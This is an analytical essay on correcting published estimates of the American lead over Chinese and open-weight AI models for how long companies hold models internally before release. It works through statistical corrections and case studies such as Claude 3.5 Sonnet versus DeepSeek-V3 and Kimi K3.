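The delays of summer and autumn 2026 suggest longer holds, and Buck says holds could lengthen again if one company pulls clearly ahead. A possible example is a model Anthropic called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that the company was using it heavily for coding and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

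Model 2 does not show that Anthropic was hiding a large advance, however. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that it was only 1.5 points above the restricted Claude Mythos 5 on the general capability index in Anthropic's report, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A later public model from Anthropic or a rival could have ended the hold on general ability fairly soon, but the hold on research ability could last much longer.

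Competition may push a company to release its ordinary models faster than in 2023, while caution leads it to hold back the few that raise new dangers. Those few matter most for estimates of a lead because they are often the most advanced.

### Models still being held are missing from the record

Outsiders usually learn how long a company held a model only after the hold ends. Suppose a company finishes a model every month and holds each one for either one month or seven, with equal probability, so the mean hold is four months. An analyst who studies only the models finished in the last six months will find that every completed hold lasted one month, because none of the seven-month holds has ended yet.

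Statisticians call this right truncation. It also occurs in studies of reporting delays. A recent case of a disease appears in a health register only if somebody reported it quickly, so the delays for recent cases look shorter than they are. Researchers had the same problem in the 1980s when they estimated the incubation period of AIDS from patients who had already fallen ill. People infected recently were in the data only if they had become ill unusually fast.

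The size of the error depends on how far back the record goes. Suppose a company finishes models at a steady rate and an analyst looks at those finished in the last W months. A hold of x months is in the record only if the model was finished at least x months ago, which is true of a fraction 1 − x/W of the models. Long holds therefore count for less than they should:

- average recorded hold = E[X(1 − X/W)] ÷ E[1 − X/W], taken over holds X shorter than W

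The table applies this to a company whose holds have an exponential distribution with a mean of four months.

| Models finished in the last | Share already released | Average hold among those released |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 48% | 1.6 months |
| 12 months | 68% | 2.4 months |
| 24 months | 83% | 3.2 months |
| 60 months | 93% | 3.7 months |

Truncation lowers the recorded average most for the company with the longer holds. If the follower's mean hold is one month, its recorded average over the last 12 months is 0.9 months, which is almost correct. The recorded difference between the two companies' holds is then 1.5 months when the true difference is three, so an analyst who adds the recorded difference to a measured lead corrects only half of the bias.

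Grouping models by completion date rather than release date, and leaving out groups too recent to be complete, reduces the undercount of long holds. As of December 2026, this makes little difference for early 2025, because a model finished then and held for a year would already be public. The short holds recorded for that period are therefore probably real, apart from models the companies will never release. The record for the second half of 2026 is still incomplete, since a model finished in July and held for seven months will not appear until February 2027.

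Sometimes outsiders know that a company is still holding a model. Statisticians call such a hold censored because its final length is unknown, though it is at least as long as the time so far. Model 2 is an example. Anthropic's risk report covered events up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, so by then the company had held the model for at least a month. An average can include censored holds. If the chance of release is the same every month, the best estimate of the mean hold is the total time all the models have been held, divided by the number released. Suppose a company released three models after one, two and three months and has held two others for four and six months so far. The completed holds average two months, but the better estimate is 16 ÷ 3, or about 5.3 months.

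The correction works only for models outsiders know about. If Anthropic had said nothing about Model 2, neither the total nor the count would have included it.

### Companies choose which dates to publish

Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address internal use, but neither specifies what companies must disclose about it. Companies have commercial reasons to say little, since disclosing a pretraining run well before release shows competitors what is coming. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a "significant information gap" about how companies use their models internally. So most publicly known dates are ones that companies were willing to publish.

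The direction of the resulting error is uncertain, but it may differ between the two countries. American companies can gain credit for caution by announcing that they held a model back. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, for example, Jackson (2026) thinks OpenAI deserves credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. An ordinary five-week hold earns no such praise, so companies have less reason to mention it. Z.ai's selling point is speed. If each side publicises the cases that suit it, the public evidence exaggerates the difference in holding periods, whereas truncation understates it. Determining which effect is larger would require a list of models that the companies did not choose.

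Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies report benchmark scores for each major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. These reports would supply the missing start dates and remove most of the problem. But a company that reported only every 90 days could still date a capability up to three months late, nearly as long as some of the holds.

### Ranges for each side

The ranges below estimate the time from the first wide internal use of a model at the relevant level to the day the public can use one. They are judgements based on the evidence above, not statistical intervals.

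| Developers and period | Plausible hold | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American, GPT-4 in 2022–23 | About 6 months | OpenAI's own statement |
| American, 2025 to spring 2026 | 2 weeks to 2 months | Dates of outside testing, all minimums |
| American, most capable models since early 2026 | 1 to 4 months | GPT-6 Astra, at least 4 weeks; Mythos Preview to Fable 5, 3.5 months |
| Chinese, since 2025 | A few hours to 2 months | One interview with one company |

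Epoch AI similarly reports that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement. The American ranges describe single companies. A comparison of countries depends on the effective holding period of each country's companies as a group, so it should use the lower half of the range unless the leading company is well ahead of the others in its country.

The Chinese range is much less certain than its narrowness suggests. Its lower end rests on Li's answer, which describes Z.ai in 2025 and counts from the end of training. Its upper end is a guess that Chinese companies, counting from first internal use, hold models no longer than American companies did in 2025. Since a hold cannot be shorter than zero, if the range is far off, the true holds must be longer. If Moonshot or DeepSeek keeps its best models for three months before release, Chinese and American holds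 could be equal, and release dates would need no correction.

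## How should uncertainty about holding periods enter the estimate?

An analyst corrects a measured lead by adding the difference between the two holding periods, but outsiders know those periods only as ranges. Using uncorrected release dates amounts to assuming the difference is zero. The analyst can instead carry the uncertainty through the calculation, either as bounds on the true lead or as a probability distribution.

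### Bounds on the true lead

The true lead is shortest if the leader held its model as briefly as possible and the follower held its model as long as possible, and longest in the opposite case.

- shortest true lead = measured lead + leader's shortest hold − follower's longest hold
- longest true lead = measured lead + leader's longest hold − follower's shortest hold

Suppose the measured lead is 7 months, the leader's hold is between 1 and 6 months, and the follower's is between 0 and 3. The true lead is then between 7 + 1 − 3 = 5 months and 7 + 6 − 0 = 13 months. This range is 8 months wide because the two hold ranges are 5 and 3 months wide, and its width is the same whatever the measured lead. If the measured lead were 1 month, the true lead would be between −1 and 7 months, so the supposed follower may have been ahead.

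Economists call this approach partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains it with missing data. If some people in a survey don't answer a yes-or-no question, the lowest possible share of the population who would say yes assumes that all the missing answers are no, and the highest assumes that they are all yes. The difference between the two equals the share of answers that are missing, so a larger survey with the same rate of non-response doesn't change it.

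The same reasoning applies to undisclosed holds. Suppose outsiders know the holds of 40% of the follower's models, which average half a month, and the other 60% could be anywhere from 0 to 3 months. The follower's mean hold is then between 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 months and 0.2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2 months, which narrows the bounds on the average true lead from 5–13 months to 6–12.8. Assuming that the undisclosed holds resemble the disclosed ones would put the follower's mean hold at half a month, but Manski considers this kind of assumption rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. It is especially doubtful here because companies choose which dates to publish.

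The bounds also depend on setting a longest possible hold for each side. A hold can't be shorter than zero, but it has no natural maximum, and without a maximum for the leader's hold, the true lead has no upper bound.

Adding assumptions narrows the bounds. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, recommends giving readers several estimates, each with the assumptions behind it. For the example, the estimates could look like this.

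| Assumption about the holds | True lead |
|---|---|
| Leader 1–6 months, follower 0–3 months | 5–13 months |
| Also, the leader holds at least as long as the follower | 7–13 months |
| Also, the difference is at most 3 months | 7–10 months |
| The holds are equal | 7 months |

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. A reader who doubts that the holds are equal can move up the table to the last assumption they accept, which they couldn't do if they saw only the estimate of 7.

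Measurements at several thresholds can also narrow the bounds, if the true lead is the same at each threshold. Suppose the same two companies have a measured lead of 7 months at one threshold and 10 at another, and every hold is within the ranges above. The first measurement gives bounds of 5–13 months and the second 8–16, so a constant true lead must be between 8 and 13. If the second measured lead were 16 months, its bounds would be 14–22 and would not overlap with the first, so either the lead changed or the ranges for the holds were too narrow. The bounds narrow only if the holds vary. If the leader always held for five months and the follower for one, the measured lead would be the same at every threshold.

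Bounds do not show which value inside them is most likely. Tamer traces this point to the economist Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 derived limits for the slope of a line fitted to inaccurate data and insisted that the data could not justify choosing any particular value between them. So the bounds give no reason to think the midpoint, 9 months, is more likely than any other value inside them.

For someone who has to plan around one number, Manski favours the minimax-regret rule, which picks the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If overestimating the lead by a month is as bad as underestimating it by a month, the rule gives 9 months. If overestimating is three times as bad, it gives 7, because the worst-case loss is then the same whether the true lead is 5 months, where it is 3 × (7 − 5) = 6, or 13 months, where it is 13 − 7 = 6. This planner uses the measured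 lead out of caution, without believing that the holds are equal.

### Probabilities, and what more releases cannot remove

Most analysts believe more than the bounds express, because both extremes require the two holds to be at opposite ends of their ranges. Suppose every value in each range is equally likely, and knowing one hold says nothing about the other. The hold difference then averages 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 months, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and there is a 93% chance that the true lead is between 6 and 12 months. An analyst who suspects that the ranges are slightly too narrow might round this to a mean hold difference of 2 months, give or take 2. (Here "give or take" and ± both mean one standard deviation.)

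The corrected average lead has two sources of error. One is ignorance of the companies' mean holds, and the other is the scatter of single measured leads around their average. If the two are unrelated, their variances add:

- corrected lead = average measured lead + believed mean hold difference
- variance of the corrected lead = (uncertainty about the mean hold difference)² + (scatter per model pair)² ÷ number of pairs

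Suppose the scatter is 3 months per pair of models and ten independent pairs have an average measured lead of 7 months. The corrected lead is 7 + 2 = 9 months. Its variance is 4 + 9/10 = 4.9, so the standard deviation is 2.2 months. With a hundred pairs, the variance is 4.09 and the standard deviation is 2.0 months.

| Model pairs | Error from scatter alone | Total, mean hold difference known to ±2 | Total, mean hold difference known to ±1 |
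|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 months | 3.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 2.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 10 | 0.9 months | 2.2 months | 1.4 months |
| 100 | 0.3 months | 2.0 months | 1.0 months |

Ninety extra pairs reduce the error by 0.2 months, while halving the uncertainty about the mean hold difference reduces it by 0.8 months with only ten pairs. Adding releases cannot bring the total error below the uncertainty about the mean holds, so after the first few pairs an analyst learns more from one reliable report of how long a company holds its models than from another year of release dates. Similarly, a larger sample in a medical study reduces random error but not uncertainty about bias (Höfler and Seaman, 2006, *Re-interpreting conventional interval estimates taking into account bias and extra-variation*).

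The ±2 describes what the analyst doesn't know, and the actual error could be close to zero. NIST, the American standards institute, likewise defines the uncertainty of a correction in its measurement guidelines as a measure of incomplete knowledge of the correction needed, and adds that the correction itself may be positive, negative or zero.

The 2 and the ±2 have to come from outside the release dates. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* notes that researchers who correct for measurement error usually take such figures from validation studies, because the data they are correcting cannot supply them. Without such a study, the figures are assumptions like those in the menu above. A narrower distribution is a stronger assumption, as *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) points out.

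The ±2 may well be too small. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, a paper on monitoring vaccines for side effects, reports that in its authors' experience people tend to severely underestimate bias, especially in studies they designed themselves. If the right figure in the example were ±4, ten pairs would give 9 ± 4.1 months.

The same paper tests for bias instead of guessing its size. It estimates a flu vaccine's "effect" on 93 health problems, such as a bruised toe, that the vaccine presumably could neither cause nor prevent. Since the true effects should be zero, the estimates show how large the bias tends to be. The equivalent for AI would be a set of model pairs for which both companies later published internal dates. Each pair would give one exact value for the error in a measured lead. Outsiders have almost no such pairs, because most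 of the internal dates they know come from American companies.

### "The holds cancel" and "I don't know which is longer"

People defend uncorrected leads by claiming either that the holds cancel, meaning that the mean holding periods are equal, or that there is no reason to think either side holds its models longer. These claims sound alike, and both leave the central estimate at the measured lead, but the second should widen the range around it.

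Suppose again that ten pairs have an average measured lead of 7 months with a scatter of 3 months per pair.

| Belief about the mean hold difference | Ten pairs | A hundred pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 ("the holds cancel") | 7 ± 0.9 months | 7 ± 0.3 months |
| 0 ± 2 ("I don't know which is longer") | 7 ± 2.2 months | 7 ± 2.0 months |
| 2 ± 2 ("the leader probably holds longer") | 9 ± 2.2 months | 9 ± 2.0 months |

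The chance that the true lead is shorter than 4 months is less than 0.1% in the first row and about 9% in the second. An analyst who has no information about holds but reports the first row's range is claiming to know that the difference is zero. Höfler and Seaman find the same mistake in ordinary confidence intervals, which are correct only if the researcher is certain there is no bias.

Thinking that either of two companies is equally likely to hold its models longer before release doesn't make the difference between their mean holding periods small. Errors may average out over many different pairs of companies, so it can seem that they cancel for a single pair too, but that pair has only one mean difference.

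A claim that the holds cancel needs a positive reason, such as a law that makes both companies wait for the same review. There may be good grounds for thinking that the two companies' holds are alike even when no one knows whether they last one month or five. If the uncertainty about each mean hold is ±2 months and the correlation between the two uncertainties is 0.8, the uncertainty about the difference is only ±1.3 months. If the leader's hold is known to the day, the difference is still as uncertain as the follower's hold.

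An analyst may also be unsure whether the holds cancel. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson 2020) studies this kind of uncertainty in general and represents it by putting only part of the probability on the assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the mean holds are equal and a 50% chance that the difference is 2 ± 2 months. The average hold difference is then 1 month with a standard deviation of 1.7, so ten pairs give 8 ± 2.0 months. But the distribution has a narrow peak at 7 and a broad hump around 9, so reporting the two possibilities separately is clearer than reporting 8, which describes neither well.

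### Correcting for only one side

Evidence about the leader's holds is easier to find than evidence about the follower's. For example, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all American, each spend months inside the company before release. Adding only those months to the measured American lead over China overstates the true lead by the follower's whole hold, because the measured lead plus the leader's hold equals the true lead plus the follower's hold.

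The table shows the error when the measured lead is 7 months and the leader holds its model for 4 months before release, so the one-sided estimate is always 11 months.

| Follower's hold | True lead | Error with no correction | Error after adding the leader's hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 11 months | 4 too short | None |
| 1 month | 10 months | 3 too short | 1 too long |
| 2 months | 9 months | 2 too short | 2 too long |
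| 3 months | 8 months | 1 too short | 3 too long |
| 4 months | 7 months | None | 4 too long |

Correcting only for the leader's hold is worse than making no correction if the follower's hold is more than half as long as the leader's. It introduces little error only if the follower releases almost immediately. That may be true of Z.ai if the hold is measured from the end of training, but it is much less certain if the hold is measured from first internal use.

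Correcting for only the leader's holding period also makes the estimate look too precise. Adding the leader's 1–6 months to a measured lead of 7 months gives a range of 8–13 months. Subtracting the follower's 0–3 months as well widens the range to 5–13 months.

Published caveats often mention only one side's holding period. For example, Epoch AI warns about closed developers' unreleased models but leaves out how long open-weight developers hold theirs, so readers can't tell from the warning how much to add to the gap. scaling01 comes closer to a usable number by arguing that American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add another month. Although this is a guess, it estimates the difference between the two sides' holding periods.

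### The break-even test

Analysts who can't agree on a distribution for the holds can ask how large the hold difference would have to be to change their conclusion. Since the true lead is the measured lead plus the hold difference, the answer takes one subtraction:

- break-even hold difference = true lead that would change the conclusion − measured lead

A measured lead of 7 months would disappear if the follower held its models 7 months longer than the leader, and it would double if the leader held its models 7 months longer than the follower. Neither is possible with the ranges used so far, in which the follower can hold at most 2 months longer and the leader at most 6. Even if the leader released every model immediately, the follower would have to hold its models for 7 months to erase the lead, which is longer than the roughly six months OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 before its release.

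A difference in holding periods can erase a short lead much more easily than a long one. The table gives the chance that this difference reaches the break-even point under two of the beliefs above, ignoring scatter.

| Measured lead | Erased, if the difference is 0 ± 2 | Doubled, if it is 0 ± 2 | Erased, if it is 2 ± 2 | Doubled, if it is 2 ± 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 31% | 31% | 7% | 69% |
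| 2 months | 16% | 16% | 2% | 50% |
| 4 months | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 7 months | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

Höfler and Seaman propose a similar test for medical studies, measuring from the edge of the confidence interval to allow for random error. They apply it to a combined analysis of trials that compared pure oxygen with ordinary air for reviving newborn babies. The death rate was about 5 percentage points higher with oxygen, and they took the lower end of the interval to be 1.4 points, so a bias of 1.4 points would make the result compatible with no difference. Most of the trials were neither properly randomised nor blinded, so Höfler and Seaman thought the necessary correction was probably larger than that, and concluded that the data did not clearly favour either treatment.

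Some decisions depend only on whether the lead exceeds a threshold. Suppose a government would ask its companies to pause for three months only if their lead were longer than three months. With ten pairs and a scatter of 3 months, the 95% interval for a measured lead of 7 months starts at 5.1. The conclusion that the lead exceeds three months stands unless the follower holds its models at least 2.1 months longer than the leader does. The ranges for the holding periods allow a difference of 2 months at most, so the government could ask for the pause, though with almost no margin, and without knowing whether the true lead is nearer 5 months or 13.

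## What do published lead estimates say once holding periods are put back in?

Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to December 2025, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch AI measures how long it had been since the leading American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model on that day, then averages these gaps. It drops the earliest record-setting model from each country because that model was probably not at the true frontier, and it counts scores within one point as equal.

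A gap measured daily keeps growing until a better Chinese model comes out. On 25 July 2025, Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3. The best Chinese score then barely moved until the data end in mid-December, so the gap grew by a day every day for almost five months. By then, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier. The seven-month average therefore includes the time until a better Chinese model replaced each record-holder, as well as the time China took to match each American score. If a Chinese company had a better model in-house that autumn, some of the growth came from holding back its release rather than from a lag in development.

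When holds are steady, a daily average is corrected in the usual way, by adding the leader's hold and subtracting the follower's. In 2025, holds plausibly ranged from two weeks to two months for American companies and from a few hours to two months for Chinese ones. The American hold minus the Chinese hold is then between −1.5 and +2 months, so the seven-month average lead becomes 5.5 to 9 months.

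Measured leads from the GPT-4 period need a larger correction. The longest daily gap, 14 months, ended when a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, and OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before its release. If the Chinese developer held its model for two months or less, the true lead at that level was 18 to 20 months, or somewhat less if the early GPT-4 was weaker than the released version. American holding periods then fell to weeks, which made the correction smaller, so the true lead probably fell more after May 2024 than the measured lead.

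### Open and closed models

Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, and Epoch AI says the gap between US and Chinese models closely resembles the gap between closed and open models. Yet in October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), half the 7-month estimate for Chinese models over nearly the same period. The 3.5-month difference is larger than any correction the 2025 holding periods allow.

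Part of the difference comes from which models count as followers. Open-weight models include American ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month after Sonnet's release. The rest comes from how the lag is measured. For the October estimate, Epoch AI measured the time between closed and open models at each score that both had reached, and ignored score differences that were not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, therefore counts as having matched GPT-4, which scored 126.

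Averaging the gap over scores that both sides have reached leaves out the scores the follower has not reached yet. In the October data, the best open-weight model scored 139.6, while o3 had reached 144.2 in April. The gap at o3's level was already six and a half months and still growing, but it did not enter the average. Holds that have not ended cause a similar problem. If a follower that used to match each level in three months now takes eight, the average stays at three until the first eight-month gap closes. Epoch AI noted that some of the omission in October was due to missing tests, because several newer open models had too few benchmark results to get a score.

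For January to May 2026, Epoch AI went back to counting day by day, which avoids this omission. It found an average lead of four months, or six if an open model must score strictly higher. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI counts an open model as level even if it wins in only 5% of the resampled versions of the index.

Epoch AI warns that unreleased closed models may make this estimate too small, but this matters more for the gap in points than for the gap in time. The clearest case in those months was Mythos Preview, a restricted model that scaling01 estimates would score 161. The best open-weight model with a score, Kimi K2.6, had 151.6, about nine points lower. The gap in time depends on when closed models passed 151.6, which they had done by November 2025, so Mythos Preview's higher score doesn't change it.

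The gap in points does change if the closed frontier includes Mythos Preview from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had an early version. The best public score was 156.6 that day, rising to 157.7 on 5 March and 159.4 on 23 April. Adding up Mythos Preview's lead over these scores for the remaining days and dividing by all 148 days in the sample raises the average gap from 8 points to about 9.7.

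Open-weight developers have unreleased models too. If they improve by 14 points a year, a hold of about a month and a half hides 1.7 points of their progress and would bring the internal gap back to eight points. A hold of that length is plausible for Chinese companies, so open-weight developers' holds could offset the effect of Mythos Preview. They are less likely to offset the effect of all the closed developers' unreleased models, since Mythos Preview was only one of them.

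Adjusting the gap in time requires the holding periods of the closed models that open models have since matched. With the same 2025 ranges, the four-month gap becomes 2.5 to 6 months, and the six-month estimate becomes 4.5 to 8. The follower's holding period can also be longer here than in a comparison between countries, because a company may sell access to a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

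Epoch AI's other reason for thinking the estimated gap is too small is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Correcting for holding periods cannot fix this problem.

Newer estimates for open-weight models range from three to seven months, with Epoch AI's cybersecurity index at the top of the range:

- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of five ECI points on 1 September and a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task models can complete, which Mozilla fitted to METR's data.
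- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Mozilla promotes open models, but its task-length estimate of 4.4 months is close to Epoch AI's four. Mozilla also reports that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the closed models' lead is shrinking. Even if developers on both sides held every model for exactly one month before release, 4.4 months would be the lead a month earlier, and today's lead would be about 4.0 months.

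People can also use a lead of this kind to estimate how long they have to prepare. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the gap in hacking ability as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before open models catch up. That window runs from when defenders get the closed model until anyone can download an equal one, so its length should include the leader's early access, with nothing subtracted for the follower's holding period. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks. For those abilities, a window counted from GPT-5.5's release would be about half a month too short.

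### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3

Outsiders rarely get development dates for both sides of a comparison, but Amodei gives them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He writes that Anthropic trained Sonnet "9-12 months ago" and that DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. The essay came out in late January 2025 (Willison (2025) linked to it on the 29th), so Anthropic trained Sonnet sometime between late January and late April 2024.

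Anthropic released Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, so the measured lead is 6.2 months. The table adds both holding periods back by measuring the lead from training instead of release.

| | Shortest true lead | Longest true lead |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet trained | Late April 2024 | Late January 2024 |
| Sonnet's hold | 1.7 months | 4.7 months |
| V3 trained | Start of November 2024 | Just before release |
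| V3's hold | 1.8 months | None |
| Measured lead | 6.2 months | 6.2 months |
| True lead | 6.1 months | 10.9 months |

Amodei concludes that V3 came close to American models "7-10 months older". That range follows if Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months before his essay and V3 about two months before it, in late November. The measured lead of 6.2 months is at the bottom of the corrected range, because Sonnet was probably held longer before release than V3.

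According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from data up to April 2024. The finished model can't have existed before then, so its hold was at most 2.6 months and the true lead at most 8.8 months. These limits are not certain, because developers may add recent data late in training, after a model already has most of its ability. But they favour the lower half of Amodei's range.

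Such training-data cutoffs are useful for other models too, because they give a maximum holding period, while the dates of outside testing give only a minimum. Anthropic gives a cutoff of November 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, and March 2025 for Claude 4 Opus, released on 22 May. The finished models were therefore at most 3.8 and 2.7 months old at release. For Claude 3 Opus, with data to August 2023 and a release on 4 March 2024, the maximum is about seven months, which is too long to help much.

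The harder problem is that V3 may not have reached Sonnet's level. Amodei says that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" on many tests, especially real-world coding. If so, China had not yet reached Sonnet's level, so the identity does not give the lead there, and 6 to 11 months is only a minimum. The lead at V3's level would also be longer than 6 to 11 months, because American companies would have passed that level before they built Sonnet.

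By contrast, Epoch AI's index scored V3 at 132.3 in its October 2025 data, above the original Sonnet's 130. (Amodei seems to mean that version of Sonnet, since the essay dates its release to 15 months after GPT-4's.) On this index, the first American models to score higher than V3 were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, only 3.4 months before V3. The true lead could still be much longer, because it is so uncertain how long OpenAI held o1 before release. The public evidence is consistent with anything from nine days to ten months, which puts the true lead between about 2 and 13 months.

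Amodei also has a stake in how long the lead is. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and the essay defends American export controls on chips and argues that people greatly overstate the threat to American leadership, a claim that a longer lead supports. Amodei is the only source for Sonnet's training date, although the data cutoff supports the later part of the window. The essay is still better evidence about holding periods than most, since Amodei counts both models from the same stage and gives a range for each.

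### Kimi K3

For Kimi K3, scaling01 found a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The gap starts when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026) or GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), which scored just below and just above Kimi K3's preliminary score. It ends on 16 July, when Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale.

Using Mythos Preview's internal date instead of its announcement date does not change this gap, because Kimi K3 scored well below Mythos Preview. The holding periods of the two OpenAI models do matter, but nobody has published them. American models up to spring 2026 were held for between two weeks and two months. Adding that range to the gap and subtracting a Chinese hold of up to two months gives a true lead of 2.9 to 7.3 months. Adding instead the extra month that scaling01 suggests for American safety testing would give a lead of 5.4 to 6.3 months.

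The forward-looking gap does depend on Mythos Preview. It runs 11 months, from Anthropic's announcement, when partners got the American model, to 7 March 2027, when the public is projected to get a Chinese model that matches it. Because the gap starts with partner access and ends with public access, it is neither a measured lead nor a true one. The table shows the gap for other starting dates.

| Start of the count | Gap to 7 March 2027 | What it measures |
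|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's public release, 9 June 2026 | 8.9 months | Measured lead |
| Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 11.0 months | Neither lead |
| First internal use, 24 February 2026 | 12.4 months | True lead plus the Chinese hold |

Subtracting the Chinese hold from the last row gives the true lead, which is 10.4 to 12.4 months if that hold is up to two months. The identity gives the same range from the first row, since 8.9 months plus Anthropic's 3.5-month hold is also 12.4 months before the Chinese hold is subtracted. The published 11 months is inside the range. It leaves out six weeks of Anthropic's internal use because it counts from the announcement, and it includes the Chinese hold because it counts to a public release, so it is exactly right if the Chinese hold is also six weeks. If the Chinese hold is longer than three weeks, correcting only the American date makes the estimate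 worse.

The range widens if Anthropic's early version was weaker than the one it tested for the system card. If the ability dates from just before the announcement, the true lead is 9 to 11 months.

The forecast adds more uncertainty than either holding period, because the 90% range for scaling01's crossing date is 5.7 months wide. Using Moonshot's trend instead of the national one gives an earlier date of 23 December 2026, and using Z.ai's gives 31 December. A country gets a capability as soon as any of its companies does, so if these company forecasts are right, the national one is more than two months too late. Moonshot's date is 9.9 months after first internal use, and subtracting the Chinese holding period leaves a true lead of about 8 to 10 months.

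### The choice of benchmark and matching rule

Kimi K3's gap also depends on the test. scaling01 calculated it on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index. Short coding problems and agent tasks make up 58% of that second index, and Kimi K3 is good at them. Only two American models scored higher, and the older of them, Claude Fable 5, was 37 days old.

| Measure | Kimi K3's gap behind American models |
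|---|---|
| Building web pages | None (Kimi K3 was ahead) |
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, nearest models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months |

The hold correction for Kimi K3 is the same in every row, between −1.5 and +2 months. Changing the index moves the gap by more than three months, and switching from nearest models to trend lines moves it by one or two months. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks would give roughly the same gap as the Artificial Analysis index, since Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of them and lost to Fable 5 on most. But scaling01 points out that these benchmarks include no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics.

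Which closed model DeepSeek-V3 is compared with depends on the matching rule. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches each record-setting open model to the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis index, which for V3 was Claude 3 Opus. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* matches V3 to GPT-4o, using an average of four benchmarks scaled so that the best result of each era is 100. GPT-4o scored 95.5 and V3 scored 94.1.

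| Who chose the match | American model | Measured lead over V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Next score up in Epoch AI's October 2025 data | o1-preview | 3.4 months |
| Amodei | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 months |
| SemiAnalysis | GPT-4o | 7.5 months |
| yaroslavvb | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 months |

The longest of these leads is nearly three times the shortest, and all four use the same Chinese release date. Some of the matches are better than others. yaroslavvb notes that the current Artificial Analysis index uses hard benchmarks on which models from 2023 score so low that their order is noisy. Claude 3 Opus came out in early 2024, so its match with V3 may have the same problem, although yaroslavvb doesn't say so. Scaling each era separately, as SemiAnalysis does, avoids this problem but makes a score of 95 mean something different in each era.

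The choice of which models to match also determines which holding period to add. Anthropic probably held Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about two months before release, while the length of OpenAI's hold on o1 is far less certain. An analyst who decides on the holding periods before choosing the match may therefore correct for the wrong company's practice.

Suppose an analyst weights the two indexes for Kimi K3 equally. The midpoints of the nearest-model gaps are 1.4 and 4.8 months, so the estimate is 3.1 months with a standard deviation of 1.7. If every value in the two hold ranges is equally likely, the hold difference averages +0.25 months with a standard deviation of 0.7. Adding it gives an estimate of 3.4 months with a standard deviation of 1.8. Learning both holds to the day would only reduce that standard deviation to 1.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from the disagreement between the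 indexes.

That comparison assumes the two indexes are meant to measure the same thing, which is doubtful. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general ability. Someone interested in general ability should therefore use only the ECI, and the uncertainty about holds is then about as large as the uncertainty that remains in the measured gap. Readers can also check the choice of index and matching rule and recalculate the lead with a different one, but they can't do that with unpublished holds.

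Hold corrections will probably matter more for the next round of estimates. Most of the American models that Chinese models had matched by mid-2026 came from companies that held them for two months or less. The most capable American models since early 2026 were held for one to four months. Chinese holds are up to two months, so the American hold minus the Chinese hold is between −1 and +4 months. When a Chinese model first matches Fable 5 on the ECI, its lag will be measured from 9 June 2026. The true lead will be that lag plus Anthropic's 3.5-month hold, minus the Chinese hold, which makes it 1.5 to 3.5 months longer than the release dates suggest. The upper end of that correction is as large as the difference between the two indexes for Kimi K3.
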